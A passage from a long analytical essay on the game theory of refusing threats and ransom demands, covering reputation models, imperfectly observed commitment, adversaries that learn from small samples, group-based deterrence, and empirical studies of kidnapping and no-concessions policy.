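An adversary that makes no threat never learns how the victim would respond to one. Levine and Fudenberg note that their result needs modifying when one side moves first, because several strategies may then look the same to an observer. Opponents can keep false beliefs about situations that never arise, because they see nothing that would correct those beliefs.

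A seller who wants a reputation for honesty can be ruined if customers wrongly think that she cheats, because they don't buy and she never gets a chance to show them otherwise. A victim of threats is better off, because the false belief that hurts her also produces the evidence against it. An adversary that wrongly expects her to pay will threaten her and see her refuse, although she loses 100 each time. An adversary that expects her to refuse will leave her alone and learn nothing further, which suits her.

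The same applies to kinds of demand she hasn't met before. Suppose an adversary considers all 1,024 policies toward ten kinds of demand equally likely, and each kind has the payoffs of the invented example. The adversary has to try each kind once, and it gives up after ten refusals. This is within the limit of 14 that the formula gives for a probability of 1 in 1,024. She loses 1,000 building her reputation, instead of the 100 she would lose if adversaries expected her to treat all demands alike.

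Levine and Fudenberg's opponents each play only once. A gang that returns to the same firm and plans ahead could behave differently, because it may accept a few refusals to find out whether the firm will eventually give way. Wolitzky explains that the guarantee can fail against such an opponent. He may suspect that once he adapts to the long-lived player's behaviour, she will switch to something worse for him, and she cannot prove him wrong by continuing that behaviour. The guarantee survives if she is much more patient than he is and her commitment already holds him to the lowest payoff she could force on him. Refusing threats seems to meet the second condition, because an adversary that stops making threats gets zero, and a victim who can only pay or refuse cannot push its payoff lower.

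If the two are equally patient, the outcome is much less certain. Kreps and Wilson analyse a store and a single competitor who each suspect that the other might be tough. Both have a reputation to protect, so they play a game of chicken in which a weak player eventually gives in. In the invented example, each round costs the adversary 5 and costs the victim 90 more than paying would. A gang that wants other victims to know that it never backs down could find it worthwhile to continue for some time.

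### A learner that only counts

The adversaries considered so far apply Bayes' rule to types and equilibrium strategies. Many real adversaries probably do something simpler, like using how often the victim has paid in the past to estimate how likely she is to pay again. The learner below is a made-up example, and the arithmetic does not come from any of these economists.

It starts with a Beta(3,1) belief about the victim's concession rate. This belief behaves as though three payments and one refusal were already on her record, so the estimate is

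(3 + payments) / (4 + payments + refusals).

The learner threatens her as long as this exceeds 5/13, the rate at which a threat breaks even.

| Refusals so far | Estimated concession rate | Expected gain from a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | +4.75 |
| 1 | 60% | +2.80 |
| 2 | 50% | +1.50 |
| 3 | 43% | +0.57 |
| 4 | 37.5% | −0.13 |

The learner stops making threats after four refusals. By then the victim has lost 400, and if the learner never forgets, she loses nothing more. If she had paid, she would have lost 10 in every round. With a discount factor of δ, her total loss is 100(1 − δ<sup>4</sup>)/(1 − δ) if she refuses and 10/(1 − δ) if she pays. She does better by refusing if δ<sup>4</sup> is above 0.9, so δ must exceed about 0.974. If a round lasts a month, she has to give a loss a year from now at least 73% of the weight of the same loss today.

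Even a CDT agent would refuse here without needing to bind itself. After one refusal, the victim has only three left to make and δ needs to exceed only about 0.966, so if starting was worthwhile, continuing is even more so. A victim does worst if she refuses three times, then loses her nerve and starts paying, because she has lost 300 and gained nothing from it.

Four refusals stop the threats by only a small margin. If making a threat reduced the adversary's payoff by 1.8 instead of 2, the break-even rate would fall to 36.9% and she would have to refuse a fifth time. She also can't build a safety margin in advance, because she gets no more chances to refuse once the threats stop.

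### Adversaries that don't share records

Kreps and Wilson found that their main model gives the same result whether the store faces 20 competitors or one competitor 20 times, because each competitor sees what happened in all the earlier rounds. If adversaries don't share what they learn, the victim has to teach each one separately that it refuses threats.

Suppose ten gangs each keep private notes and all learn like the one above. The victim then loses 4,000 before they all leave her alone, compared with 400 if they shared their notes. If the gangs take turns, each comes back only every tenth round, so she must be more patient. Her discount factor per round must then exceed 0.9<sup>1/40</sup>, or about 0.997.

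The number of gangs matters less than how often each returns. Four refusals cost a victim less than paying only if she meets the same gang more than 40 times, including the times it decides not to threaten her. If every gang visits her only three times, none learns enough to stop, and she loses 100 at each visit. Against adversaries that never come back, a record of refusals helps only if it reaches those that haven't come yet. If she faces ten gangs that do come back, making all her refusals public would be worth up to 3,600 to her.

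### Records that fade

Adversaries may also forget. If the counting learner returns to its initial belief after T quiet rounds, the victim has to refuse four more times. She then loses 400 in each cycle, while a payer would lose 10(4 + T) over the same period. If she doesn't discount the future, refusal is worthwhile only if deterrence lasts more than 36 quiet rounds. With a discount factor of 0.99 she needs at least 46, and with 0.98 at least 71.

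The outcome also depends on what the learner forgets. If it remembers the last K rounds, including quiet ones without threats, each quiet round pushes the refusals further back until they drop out of memory. The learner then makes four threats in every K + 1 rounds, and refusal is worthwhile only if K is at least 40. A learner that remembers the victim's last four answers, however old, would stay away permanently, because quiet rounds produce no new answers to replace the refusals.

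*Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) proves that a patient player can secure the commitment payoff by taking the highest action every round, even if opponents remember only one round. Earlier work by Liu and Skrzypacz guaranteed this only when memories were long enough. The guarantee suits a seller, who shows her quality in each round, but a victim can show her resolve only when someone threatens her. If her refusals deter threats for even one round, an adversary with a one-round memory no longer has any evidence of that resolve.

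Liu and Skrzypacz found that limited memory can also produce cycles. In the trust games they studied, which Wolitzky summarises, opponents trust a player more the longer ago she last betrayed someone. After K rounds without a betrayal, her remembered record is clean, and she exploits their trust as much as she can, then has to rebuild it. A refuser is less exposed to this temptation because she has nothing to concede until a demand arrives, so she can't choose when to exploit her reputation.

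Gradual forgetting causes a different pattern. If each past answer loses 1% of its weight every round, the counting learner's estimate drifts back towards its initial 75%. After the first few refusals, the learner settles into threatening the victim about once every 23 rounds. She refuses each time and loses a little over 4 per round on average, less than half of what a payer loses. If the answers lose 5% of their weight per round, the learner threatens her every four or five rounds and she loses more than 20 per round. Refusing and paying break even when the answers lose roughly 2% of their weight per round, at which rate the learner threatens her in about a tenth of all rounds. Fading memory therefore adds to the undeterred share even when no adversary is scripted or miscalculates.

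A victim may have some control over her record. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) studies a patient player who can erase entries from her record, and finds that she then needs a delay that lowers her payoff to show what type she is. A longer expected lifespan leaves players with short records worse off and slows reputation building. Ransom victims who can hide payments would probably face a similar problem. If an adversary finds only two refusals, the victim may have received only two demands, or she may have received twelve and hidden ten payments.

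Some refusals also end the game. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) studies games in which the players' actions can end their relationship permanently, and finds that little can be said about reputation without strong assumptions about how this happens. A firm that goes bankrupt because it refused a ransom gains nothing from what the adversary learned. If each refusal carries a 5% chance of destroying the victim, about 19% of victims who set out to refuse four times won't survive to benefit when the threats stop.

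### Reputations that wear away

Even if nobody forgets, a reputation may not last. Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee concerns the victim's average payoff from the beginning of the game, which depends mostly on the early rounds. With a discount factor of 0.99, rounds after the first few hundred hardly affect the average. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson studied those later rounds in 2004 and found that reputations usually disappear.

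Their theorem, as Wolitzky presents it, concerns opponents who see the player's acts through noise, so that any observation could follow any act. Once she has kept up the committed behaviour for a long time, the opponents expect it to continue, and one bad observation barely affects them. She then has a reason to deviate occasionally, since they will attribute the deviation to noise. Her deviations may be rare, but she makes infinitely many of them, and in the long run the opponents almost certainly learn that she was never committed.

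The counting learner shows how the temptation arises. Suppose it threatens the victim by mistake after she has refused four times. If she refuses, she loses 100 and it continues to leave her alone. If she pays 10, its estimate rises to 44%, and she has to refuse twice more to bring the estimate below the 5/13 threshold. Paying would therefore lose her 210 in total, so she refuses. But if earlier mistakes have already brought her record to six refusals, a payment raises the estimate only to 36%, which is still below the threshold, so she can pay 10 with no immediate consequence. A second payment would bring the threats back.

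The theorem excludes commitments that would already be a best reply for both sides within a single round. Refusal is one of these if it deters everyone, because a victim whom nobody threatens gains nothing by giving it up. Refusal stops being her best reply when some scripted or mistaken threats still arrive, because she can save 90 by paying one of them. Each such threat costs her 100 if she refuses and gives her another opportunity to wear down her own reputation by paying.

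The theorem also applies only to a player who can choose again in each round. A committed victim doesn't make the deviations that would expose her. Against adversaries that learn, commitment may matter more at the end than at the beginning, because an uncommitted victim has good reasons to refuse the first four demands but may have none to refuse the twentieth.

### Early concessions and inherited records

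For Kreps and Wilson's store, a single concession destroys its reputation because it proves that the store is weak. The counting learner can still be deterred after a payment, but each payment raises the number of refusals needed. A victim who has paid c times needs at least 3.8 + 1.6c refusals, rounded up to a whole number.

| Payments on record | Refusals needed | Cost of making them | Quiet rounds needed to recover the cost | Lowest discount factor at which it is worthwhile |
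|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 400 | 36 | 0.974 |
| 1 | 6 | 600 | 54 | 0.983 |
| 3 | 9 | 900 | 81 | 0.988 |
| 5 | 12 | 1,200 | 108 | 0.991 |
| 10 | 20 | 2,000 | 180 | 0.995 |

A victim who pays the first demand and refuses every later one loses 610 in total, compared with 400 if she had refused from the start, even though paying looked 90 cheaper at the time. Each payment also raises the discount factor she needs for refusing to be worthwhile, so she may be patient enough to start refusing before a payment but not after it. At a discount factor of 0.98, for example, a victim who has never paid does better to refuse, but after a single payment she does better to keep paying.

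New managers who take over a firm with ten payments on its record face the costs in the last row of the table, even though they never paid anyone themselves. Even if they follow the same policy as a new firm, demonstrating it costs them five times as much. They would save 1,600 if they could persuade adversaries to disregard their predecessors' record. Announcing a change of policy probably won't be enough, because a firm that intends to keep paying can make the same announcement.

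A bad record does less lasting damage if adversaries already believe that victims can change. Wolitzky describes a result by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson for games in which the long-lived player's type has a small, constant chance of being replaced each round. At any point in the game, she has the same payoff guarantee as a newcomer whose initial reputation is that chance multiplied by the original probability of commitment. Suppose adversaries think a firm has a 1% chance of getting new managers in any round, and that one in ten new management teams is committed to refusing. The product is one in a thousand, so by the earlier calculation the firm should allow for up to 14 costly refusals, however many ransoms it has paid before.

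## Commitments seen through noise or a few observations

The counting learner described above sees every refusal and records it correctly. Real adversaries often rely on rumour, or on three or four cases, and may mistake a victim who refuses for one who pays. A victim can then refuse every threat and still fail to deter new ones.

Game theorists measure that benefit against the Stackelberg payoff, the most a player can get by committing first to a strategy that the other player sees and answers with its best reply. It is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who showed in 1934 that a firm can profit by committing to a large output before its rival chooses. In the invented example, where the demand is 10 and the harm is 100, a perfectly visible commitment to refuse is worth 10 per encounter against adversaries that respond to incentives, because a victim who cannot commit pays every demand.

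### Bagwell's example

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that slight noise in what the follower observes can eliminate the leader's whole advantage from committing first. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, which one can read as two firms choosing how much to produce. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

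| | Follower cuts back | Follower holds |
|---|---|---|
| Leader expands | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader holds | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the firms choose at the same time, the leader holds, because holding earns it 1 more whatever the follower does. The follower then holds too, and each gets 4. If the follower can see the leader's choice, the leader does better by expanding. The follower then cuts back, because that earns it 2 instead of 1, and the leader gets 5.

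Now suppose the follower only receives a 99% accurate report of the leader's choice, and both firms expect the leader to expand for certain. If the follower receives a report that the leader held, it concludes that the report is wrong and cuts back anyway. But then the leader could hold and earn 6, so expanding for certain cannot be an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium in pure strategies (where neither firm randomises), both hold and the follower ignores the report. The same argument works if the report is wrong once in a million times.

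The leader cannot back out of its choice in this story, so its commitment is real. It still loses its advantage because the follower thinks it already knows what the leader did. If the leader expects the follower not to believe that it expanded, it has no reason to expand.

### What a little randomness restores

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. With reports that are 99% accurate, the example has two further equilibria. In the one that is better for the leader, the leader expands 99% of the time and holds 1%. A report that the leader held is then as likely to be true as false, so the follower has no reason to prefer either reply. If the follower holds after about 51% of such reports, the leader is indifferent too. The leader earns about 4.99 on average, almost the full 5.

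This equilibrium requires reports that are at least 75% accurate. Expanding lowers the leader's payoff by 1 compared with holding, but raises it by 2 whenever it changes the follower's reply. If reports have accuracy p, expanding can raise the chance of the better reply by at most 2p − 1, so it is worthwhile only if 2(2p − 1) is at least 1.

Van Damme and Hurkens prove that Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small, and they propose a theory of equilibrium selection that picks it. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that with more players, at least one outcome of the noiseless game is still approximately an equilibrium outcome when the noise is small, unless the payoffs contain special coincidences. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable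 Commitment*, consider the selection theory unusual because it picks a mixed equilibrium, in which the leader could switch actions without losing anything. Most theories favour Bagwell's equilibrium, in which each firm would lose by deviating.

### The same problem for a victim

A victim of threats is in a better position than Bagwell's leader, because if she refuses to give in and nobody threatens her, she has nothing to gain by becoming willing to give in. Refusal with no threats is therefore an equilibrium even if adversaries cannot see her policy at all, though she would also lose nothing by switching.

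Scripted adversaries remove this protection. The following calculation is not Bagwell's, but it applies his reasoning to the invented example. Suppose that 5% of adversaries are scripted and that the rest mistake a refuser for a payer, or a payer for a refuser, 1% of the time. The victim chooses once between always refusing and always paying. If the responsive adversaries were certain that she refuses, they would dismiss any report that she pays and never threaten her. She would then lose 5 per encounter by refusing the scripted adversaries but only 0.5 by paying them, so she would choose to pay. The adversaries can work this out, so in the only pure equilibrium they all threaten her, she always pays, and she loses 10 per encounter.

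In the best mixed equilibrium, she chooses to refuse with probability of about 99.4%. A report that she pays is then just credible enough to make responsive adversaries indifferent between threatening her and not, and they threaten her after about 53% of such reports. She loses about 5.5 on average, compared with 5 if they could see her policy perfectly. If many victims are in her position, about one in 160 chooses to pay, which gives adversaries a reason to read the reports.

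Adolph and Wolfstetter added imperfectly observed commitments to the chain store game. In Kreps and Wilson's version, competitors suspect that the store may prefer fighting. Adolph and Wolfstetter assume instead that, with a small probability, the store can bind itself at the outset to a plan for every town, and that competitors observe this plan with slight noise. They conclude that competitors enter every town and the store never fights.

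To see why, suppose the plan did include fights, and consider the last town where it prescribes one. Neither kind of store fights after that, so an unbound store has no reputation left to protect there and will share the market. A bound store would plan this fight only if the threat kept the competitor out. But an unbound store also wants to keep him out, so it copies the plan in every earlier town, and he never learns which kind of store he faces. He still thinks a bound store unlikely, so he enters. Seeing the plan doesn't change his mind, because he is already sure what a bound store would have chosen, and an unbound store would announce the same plan.

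The bound store suffers here because too few stores are like it. A committed victim has the same problem if adversaries cannot distinguish her from victims who cannot commit and too few of the whole group would refuse (fewer than 8/13 in the invented example). However, Adolph and Wolfstetter excluded plans that randomise, and they acknowledge that allowing them might produce several equilibria, as in Bagwell's game.

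### When looking costs something

An adversary may need time or money to get its information, perhaps a day of research on each victim. Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, show that in many standard games even a small cost of observation leaves the leader with the same payoff as if its action were unobservable. A follower that is already sure what the leader did won't bother to check, so the leader has no reason to choose an action for its effect on the follower.

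Várdy found in 2004 that random choices can solve this problem in games with only a few options, provided the cost of checking is low. The leader has to be unpredictable enough to make checking worthwhile. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) explains why randomising does not help in Morgan and Várdy's games. Players there choose from a continuous range, and under certain regularity assumptions such games have no equilibrium in which anyone randomises.

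The result depends on what kind of observation the follower can buy. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, studies a contest in which the follower chooses how precise a signal to buy, and finds a mixed equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment. Morgan and Várdy themselves found that the value returns if players are not fully rational, for example if they make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lower their payoff more.

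### Observers who are already certain

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer trace all these failures to the assumption that the follower is certain of the leader's act before seeing any evidence, which makes the evidence worthless to the follower. They consider this certainty unrealistic, because people nearly always have some doubt about one another's rationality, preferences or beliefs. If the doubt affects the follower's best reply, the follower has a reason to look at the evidence, and the leader has a reason to influence it. They also discuss an earlier model by Maggi, in which the leader's private information restores most of the advantage without any randomising. Victims probably resemble Maggi's leader, since an adversary rarely knows how proud they are or how much money they can raise.

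Commitment also works better if the adversary either sees the policy correctly or sees nothing, and knows which. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer give an example in which the leader earns 7 by expanding if the follower cuts back. If the leader holds instead, it earns 6 from a follower that sees its choice and 10 from one that sees nothing and cuts back anyway. Expanding is an equilibrium if at least three-quarters of followers can see the leader's choice. For the victim who faces 5% scripts, the corresponding threshold is about 47% of responsive adversaries. If fewer can see her policy, she would lose less from the threats she attracted by secretly becoming a payer than she loses by refusing the scripts.

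In *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (a 1998 working paper, published in a journal in 2000), Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction on students in Berlin, using a game with the same structure as his. Each leader drew a chip from an urn to determine whether the follower would get a true report. The main sessions each had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who changed partners in each of five rounds. An extra session had 11 of each and lasted ten rounds.

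| Chance of a false report | Leaders who expanded in the first round | Leaders who expanded in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

In Bagwell's pure equilibrium, leaders facing any noise hold. In Huck and Müller's experiment, most beginners facing 10% noise did hold, but with practice they expanded more often. Leaders in the noiseless session started varying their choices, and Huck and Müller think they were bored because they had nothing left to learn. Followers mostly believed the reports. After a report of expansion, they held in 16 of 212 cases (7.5%), compared with 10.4% of cases for followers who saw the expansion directly.

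The experiment shows that ordinary people don't reason their way to Bagwell's equilibrium, at least in a simple game for small stakes. Large frictions may still matter. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer describe an experiment by Morgan and Várdy in which leaders kept their advantage when observation was cheap and lost it when observation was expensive.

### Does a naive adversary escape the result?

A record-based adversary that believes whatever its records contain behaves like Huck and Müller's followers, but more consistently. Against such a follower, the leader in Bagwell's example gets 4.98 by expanding and 4.02 by holding, so it always expands and has no need to randomise. For a victim of threats, errors in the records only add to the share of adversaries that are not deterred. If no adversaries are scripts, refusing is better than paying as long as the adversary misreads fewer than one policy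 in 11 (about 9.1%). If 5% are scripts, the limit is about 4.8%.

Refusing also works against the counting learner when its observations are somewhat noisy. If the learner records one refusal in ten as a payment, the victim has to refuse about five and a half times on average before it stops making threats, instead of four. Refusing fails only if these errors make a victim who always refuses appear to pay at least 5/13 of the time.

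Naive adversaries may not stay naive, though, if they can learn which evidence deserves attention. In *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, Oechssler and Schlag compared several models of how populations learn or evolve. Only one, in which players continuously adjust towards their best reply, always led to the Stackelberg outcome under noise. In the published version, *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, they report that almost all the processes can end with no advantage for the leader, and that for many this is the only possible outcome.

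One plausible reason is that when nearly every leader expands, followers who ignore the reports do about as well as those who read them. Followers can then stop reading them, and leaders can start holding without consequence. Bagwell's argument therefore doesn't apply to a single adversary with a fixed habit of trusting its records, but it may apply to a population of adversaries that copies whatever has been profitable.

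### Estimating a policy from a few samples

Even an adversary with perfectly accurate records has to infer the policy behind them. In *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, Muthukumar and Sahai (2019) study a leader who has committed to a randomized strategy. The follower sees N independent draws from it and best-responds as if the observed frequencies were the leader's strategy. The follower assumes the leader is committed and knows nothing about the leader's preferences, so it cannot dismiss the evidence as Bagwell's follower does.

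In one of their examples, the leader takes a certain action with probability p. She receives p if the follower thinks that p is at most 1/2, and −p if it thinks that p is higher. If the follower can see p itself, she does best to choose 1/2, which earns her 1/2. But if it has to estimate p from an odd number of draws, the estimate is too high half of the time, and her average payoff from that choice is zero. More draws would not help, because half of the estimates would still be above 1/2, even though they would cluster more closely around it.

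The best commitment often lies on a boundary like this, because the leader gets the most by pushing the follower until it is indifferent between replies. The Stackelberg payoff is defined on the assumption that the follower then breaks the tie in her favour. Muthukumar and Sahai consider games where the leader has two acts, her ideal commitment is random, and her payoff drops suddenly if the follower changes its reply. They prove that, as the number of draws grows, her average shortfall approaches at least half of that drop.

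Their remedy is for the leader to move her commitment slightly away from the boundary, by less as N grows. If she moves too little, the follower's estimate often lands on the wrong side, but moving too far gives up more than she needs to. When the follower in the example sees 100 draws, committing to 0.5 earns the leader only about 0.04 on average, while committing to 0.4 earns about 0.39. With 10,000 draws, she can commit to 0.485 and earn about 0.48.

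In general, the shortfall with a well-chosen margin shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. Muthukumar and Sahai also show that the leader can gain little by exploiting the follower's errors, since her maximum gain over the Stackelberg payoff shrinks at the same rate. They simulated random security games in which a defender guards one of five targets and an attacker sees a sample of her past choices. The ideal commitment did badly on average, and the one with a margin did much better even when the attacker had seen a great many choices.

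### How many encounters reveal a 97% concession rate

The rule described earlier, of conceding slightly too rarely, puts the victim almost exactly at the limit. In Chicken, the victim swerves 97% of the time, just under the limit of about 97.14%.

An adversary that relies on records has to distinguish these two rates, which differ by about 0.14 percentage points. After N encounters, the standard error of its estimate, roughly the typical distance from the true rate, is √(0.97 × 0.03/N). This takes about 14,000 encounters to shrink to the size of the gap, and even then about one observer in six would estimate a rate above the limit. Reducing that to one in twenty takes about 39,000 encounters. After ten encounters, there is a 74% chance that you have swerved every time and have the same record as someone who always swerves.

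Keeping your rate of swerving some margin below the limit helps here too. Suppose other drivers know how you responded to 100 earlier drivers who had committed to going straight. If you swerved at a rate above the limit, they commit as well. Otherwise they accept the fair coin toss, which is worth 2 to you on average. Suppose also that 5% of drivers commit regardless of your record.

| How often you swerve | Chance that your record looks too lenient | Average loss to a committed driver | Average result per encounter |
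|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 1 | −1.00 |
| 97% | 42% | 3.97 | −0.68 |
| 95% | 12% | 5.95 | +0.71 |
| 90% | 0.2% | 10.9 | +1.33 |
| Never | 0% | 100 | −3.10 |

At 97% you do only slightly better than someone who always swerves, and the best rate is close to 90%. Never swerving does worst because 5% of drivers commit regardless. Without those drivers, never swerving would earn the full 2.

In the invented example, a victim who concedes 38% of the time is also close to her limit of 5/13, or about 38.5%. The standard error of her observed concession rate shrinks to the size of that gap only after about 11,000 encounters. If she concedes a third of the time instead, this takes only about 85 encounters, and her average loss from a scripted threat rises only from about 66 to 70.

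### Why flat refusal is easier to recognise

A policy of always refusing looks the same in every encounter. Muthukumar and Sahai note that a leader whose ideal commitment isn't random needs no margin, because the follower can estimate it exactly from a single observation. More sceptical adversaries need only a little more evidence. In the invented example, a victim who conceded at the threshold rate of 5/13 would refuse seven demands in a row only about 3% of the time. In Chicken, a driver at the threshold refuses to swerve once in 35 encounters, so would refuse twice in a row less than 0.1% of the time.

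This affects the choice between always refusing and conceding at random. With 5% scripts and responsive adversaries that know the victim's exact concession rate, she loses 3.5 per encounter if she concedes a third of the time and 5 if she always refuses. But suppose the responsive adversaries know only her last seven answers and treat the share of concessions among them as her true rate. There is a 43% chance that she conceded at least three times and therefore looks worth threatening. Her average loss is then about 32 per encounter, more than three times what she would lose by always paying, while always refusing would still lose her only 5.

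Flat refusal can also tolerate some errors in the record, depending on how high the adversary's threshold is. If an adversary records one refusal in a hundred as a payment, a flat refuser appears to concede 1% of the time, far below the 38% threshold. But the threshold for the cheap email extortion described earlier is about 1%, so the same error rate could make her look worth threatening.

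## Adversaries that judge the group, with evidence from kidnapping and ransomware

A kidnapper who stops a car with two foreigners in it rarely knows how they or their families answered earlier demands. But he may know their nationality and have heard what happened to other hostages from the same country. This makes him a group-based adversary, who will treat a victim like her compatriots even if she has a long record of refusing every demand.

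A class that usually refuses protects all its members, including those who would pay. Economists call such a benefit a public good and expect people to supply too little of it, because each person bears all the losses from her own refusal but receives only a tiny part of the benefit.

### One member among a thousand

Suppose a class has 1,000 members, and adversaries know how many of them pay but not which ones. The payoffs are the same as in the invented example, with a demand of 10 and a harm of 100, so responsive adversaries threaten members only if more than 5/13 of them pay. 5% of adversaries are scripted and threaten everyone.

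| Members who pay | Adversaries that make threats | Payer's loss per encounter | Refuser's loss per encounter | Loss to the whole class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Scripts only | – | 5 | 5,000 |
| 384 | Scripts only | 0.5 | 5 | 3,272 |
| 385 | All | 10 | 100 | 65,350 |
| 1,000 | All | 10 | – | 10,000 |

Each member is better off if everyone refuses than if everyone pays. But in any class with both payers and refusers, a payer loses a tenth as much as a refuser. The class as a whole does best with 384 payers, because responsive adversaries still stay away and fewer members suffer losses from refusing the scripts.

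A refuser who knew that exactly 384 others paid would have a selfish reason to keep refusing, because if she paid too, the threats would start and she would lose 10 instead of 5. But if all she knows is that the class is still below the threshold, refusing is better for her only if she sees at least a 47% chance that her own switch would push it over. Hardly anyone in a class of a thousand strangers can believe that, so members drift into paying. Once the class has crossed the threshold, a refuser loses 100 in every encounter, and the remaining refusers soon start paying too.

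The scripts start this drift. Without them, a refuser in a class below the threshold would never face a demand and would lose nothing by her policy. With an undeterred share of 5%, refusal is still the better policy for the class, but each member has a reason to leave the losses from refusing to others.

An FDT agent takes into account that members who reason as she does will also answer as she does. If everyone else pays, her refusal deters the adversary only if at least 616 members, herself included, share her reasoning. She loses 10 by paying. By refusing, she loses 5 if enough members share her reasoning and 100 if too few do, so she should be about 95% sure that enough do before she refuses.

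### Why hidden refusers die out

Economists who study the evolution of preferences ask which preferences survive if materially successful people leave more descendants or imitators. When players know each other's preferences, evolution usually favours preferences other than self-interest. Schwarz's proud man is an example, since blackmailers who can see his pride leave him alone and he ends up richer than his less proud neighbours.

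The proud man loses his advantage if nobody can see what he is like. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed in 2007 that when players meet at random and cannot see each other's preferences, evolution leads back to self-interest. Blackmailers then treat the proud man like anyone else, and he is ruined more often than people who pay.

The outcome is less clear when players sometimes get a glimpse of each other's preferences. In a strict Nash equilibrium, anyone who changes strategy alone does worse. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that such an equilibrium may stop being stable even if players only very rarely receive a signal that fully reveals the opponent's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that when the signals are almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium remains stable, however often they arrive.

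In the invented example, a class in which everyone pays and every adversary threatens is in a strict equilibrium. Applied loosely to threats, the first result suggests how a different type of member might invade it. She pays ordinary adversaries and refuses only those that have certainly seen her type. She loses no more than her neighbours in most encounters, and nothing in the few where the adversary sees her type and stays away. But she has to know which adversaries have seen it, and those that have will pretend they haven't, so the problem of the feigned script returns.

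Weak signals would not protect a refuser. If 1% of the group refuses, an adversary will spare a member only if it sees a sign that is about 160 times as common among refusers as among payers. A stern letterhead is far less informative than that, even if every adversary notices it.

A similar puzzle in decision theory is called 2TDT-1CDT. TDT is timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. In one version, 99 TDT agents and one CDT agent, whom nobody can identify, are randomly paired to play the prisoner's dilemma once. Two cooperators get 3 each, and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The TDT agents cooperate because their partner is probably another TDT agent who will choose as they do. They average 2.97, while the CDT agent defects and gets 5.

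The TDT agents have reason to keep cooperating as long as at least a third of their potential partners are TDT agents. Throughout that range, the CDT agents do better than the TDT agents, just as payers do better than refusers in the class of a thousand.

One suggested remedy is for the TDT agents to defect against everyone whenever a CDT agent is among them, so that nobody gains by sending one. This can influence someone who chooses which agent to send. But a random mutation, like a script, doesn't respond to incentives, so if the CDT agent arose that way, the remedy only destroys cooperation. Another reply is that hiding one's code is an advantage under any theory, so the result is no argument against TDT. That seems right, but it doesn't help refusers whose group includes a hidden payer. They need a way to make payments visible or expensive, and governments have tried to provide both.

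### Does refusal keep people from being taken?

The United States has professed a policy of making no concessions to terrorist kidnappers since March 1973. That month the Palestinian group Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of the man who had killed Senator Robert Kennedy. President Nixon told a press conference that the government would not give in to blackmail, and hours later the gunmen murdered two Americans and a Belgian. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Jenkins (2018) traces the policy to Nixon's statement, not to any review of what deters kidnappers.

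In the University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database, Jenkins found 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, with 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s, 48 in the 2000s and 46 from 2010 to 2016. The database also has 149 cases involving Britons, 143 involving French citizens and 108 involving Germans. The United States and Britain, the two countries with the clearest policies of refusal, therefore top the list. RAND's studies of the 1970s had also found little correlation between a government's policy and later kidnappings.

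These counts are weak evidence against deterrence, because nobody knows how many people of each nationality were within the kidnappers' reach. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) has the same problem. It studied 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001 and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. It counted 225 Americans and 143 French citizens. If three times as many Americans as French were in dangerous places, each American was about half as likely as each French citizen to be taken hostage.

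In 2012 a US Treasury official claimed that hostage-takers preferred not to seize Americans or Britons because they knew no ransom would follow. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) tested this in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* by following groups of countries over time, a method less sensitive to how many citizens each country has abroad. In their statistical model, they assumed that kidnappings occur at random around an average rate, allowed that rate to jump at dates estimated from the data, and measured how it changed with the terrorists' success in winning concessions.

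One study sorted countries into three cohorts, made up of the United States and the United Kingdom, the rest of the European Union, and ten "Concessionaires" that reportedly pay ransoms. Jenkins gives the share of cases in which the kidnappers won something.

| Hostages from | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
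| Ten "Concessionaires" | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and colleagues estimate that successful negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the cohort. The 87% figure is their estimate of the increase that the United States and the United Kingdom avoided by refusing. Over the whole period from 1978, they estimate an effect of 26% to 57%. They do not claim that refusal makes anyone safe, since terrorists also seize hostages out of grievance or to attract attention.

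The study is better designed to detect deterrence, but its estimates could still be too high. A terrorist group that is growing stronger may both take more hostages and bargain more successfully, even if neither causes the other. Jenkins notes that after 2001 al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find than Americans. The cohorts also overlap, because eight of the ten Concessionaires belong to the European Union, so their results are weaker confirmation than three independent results would be.

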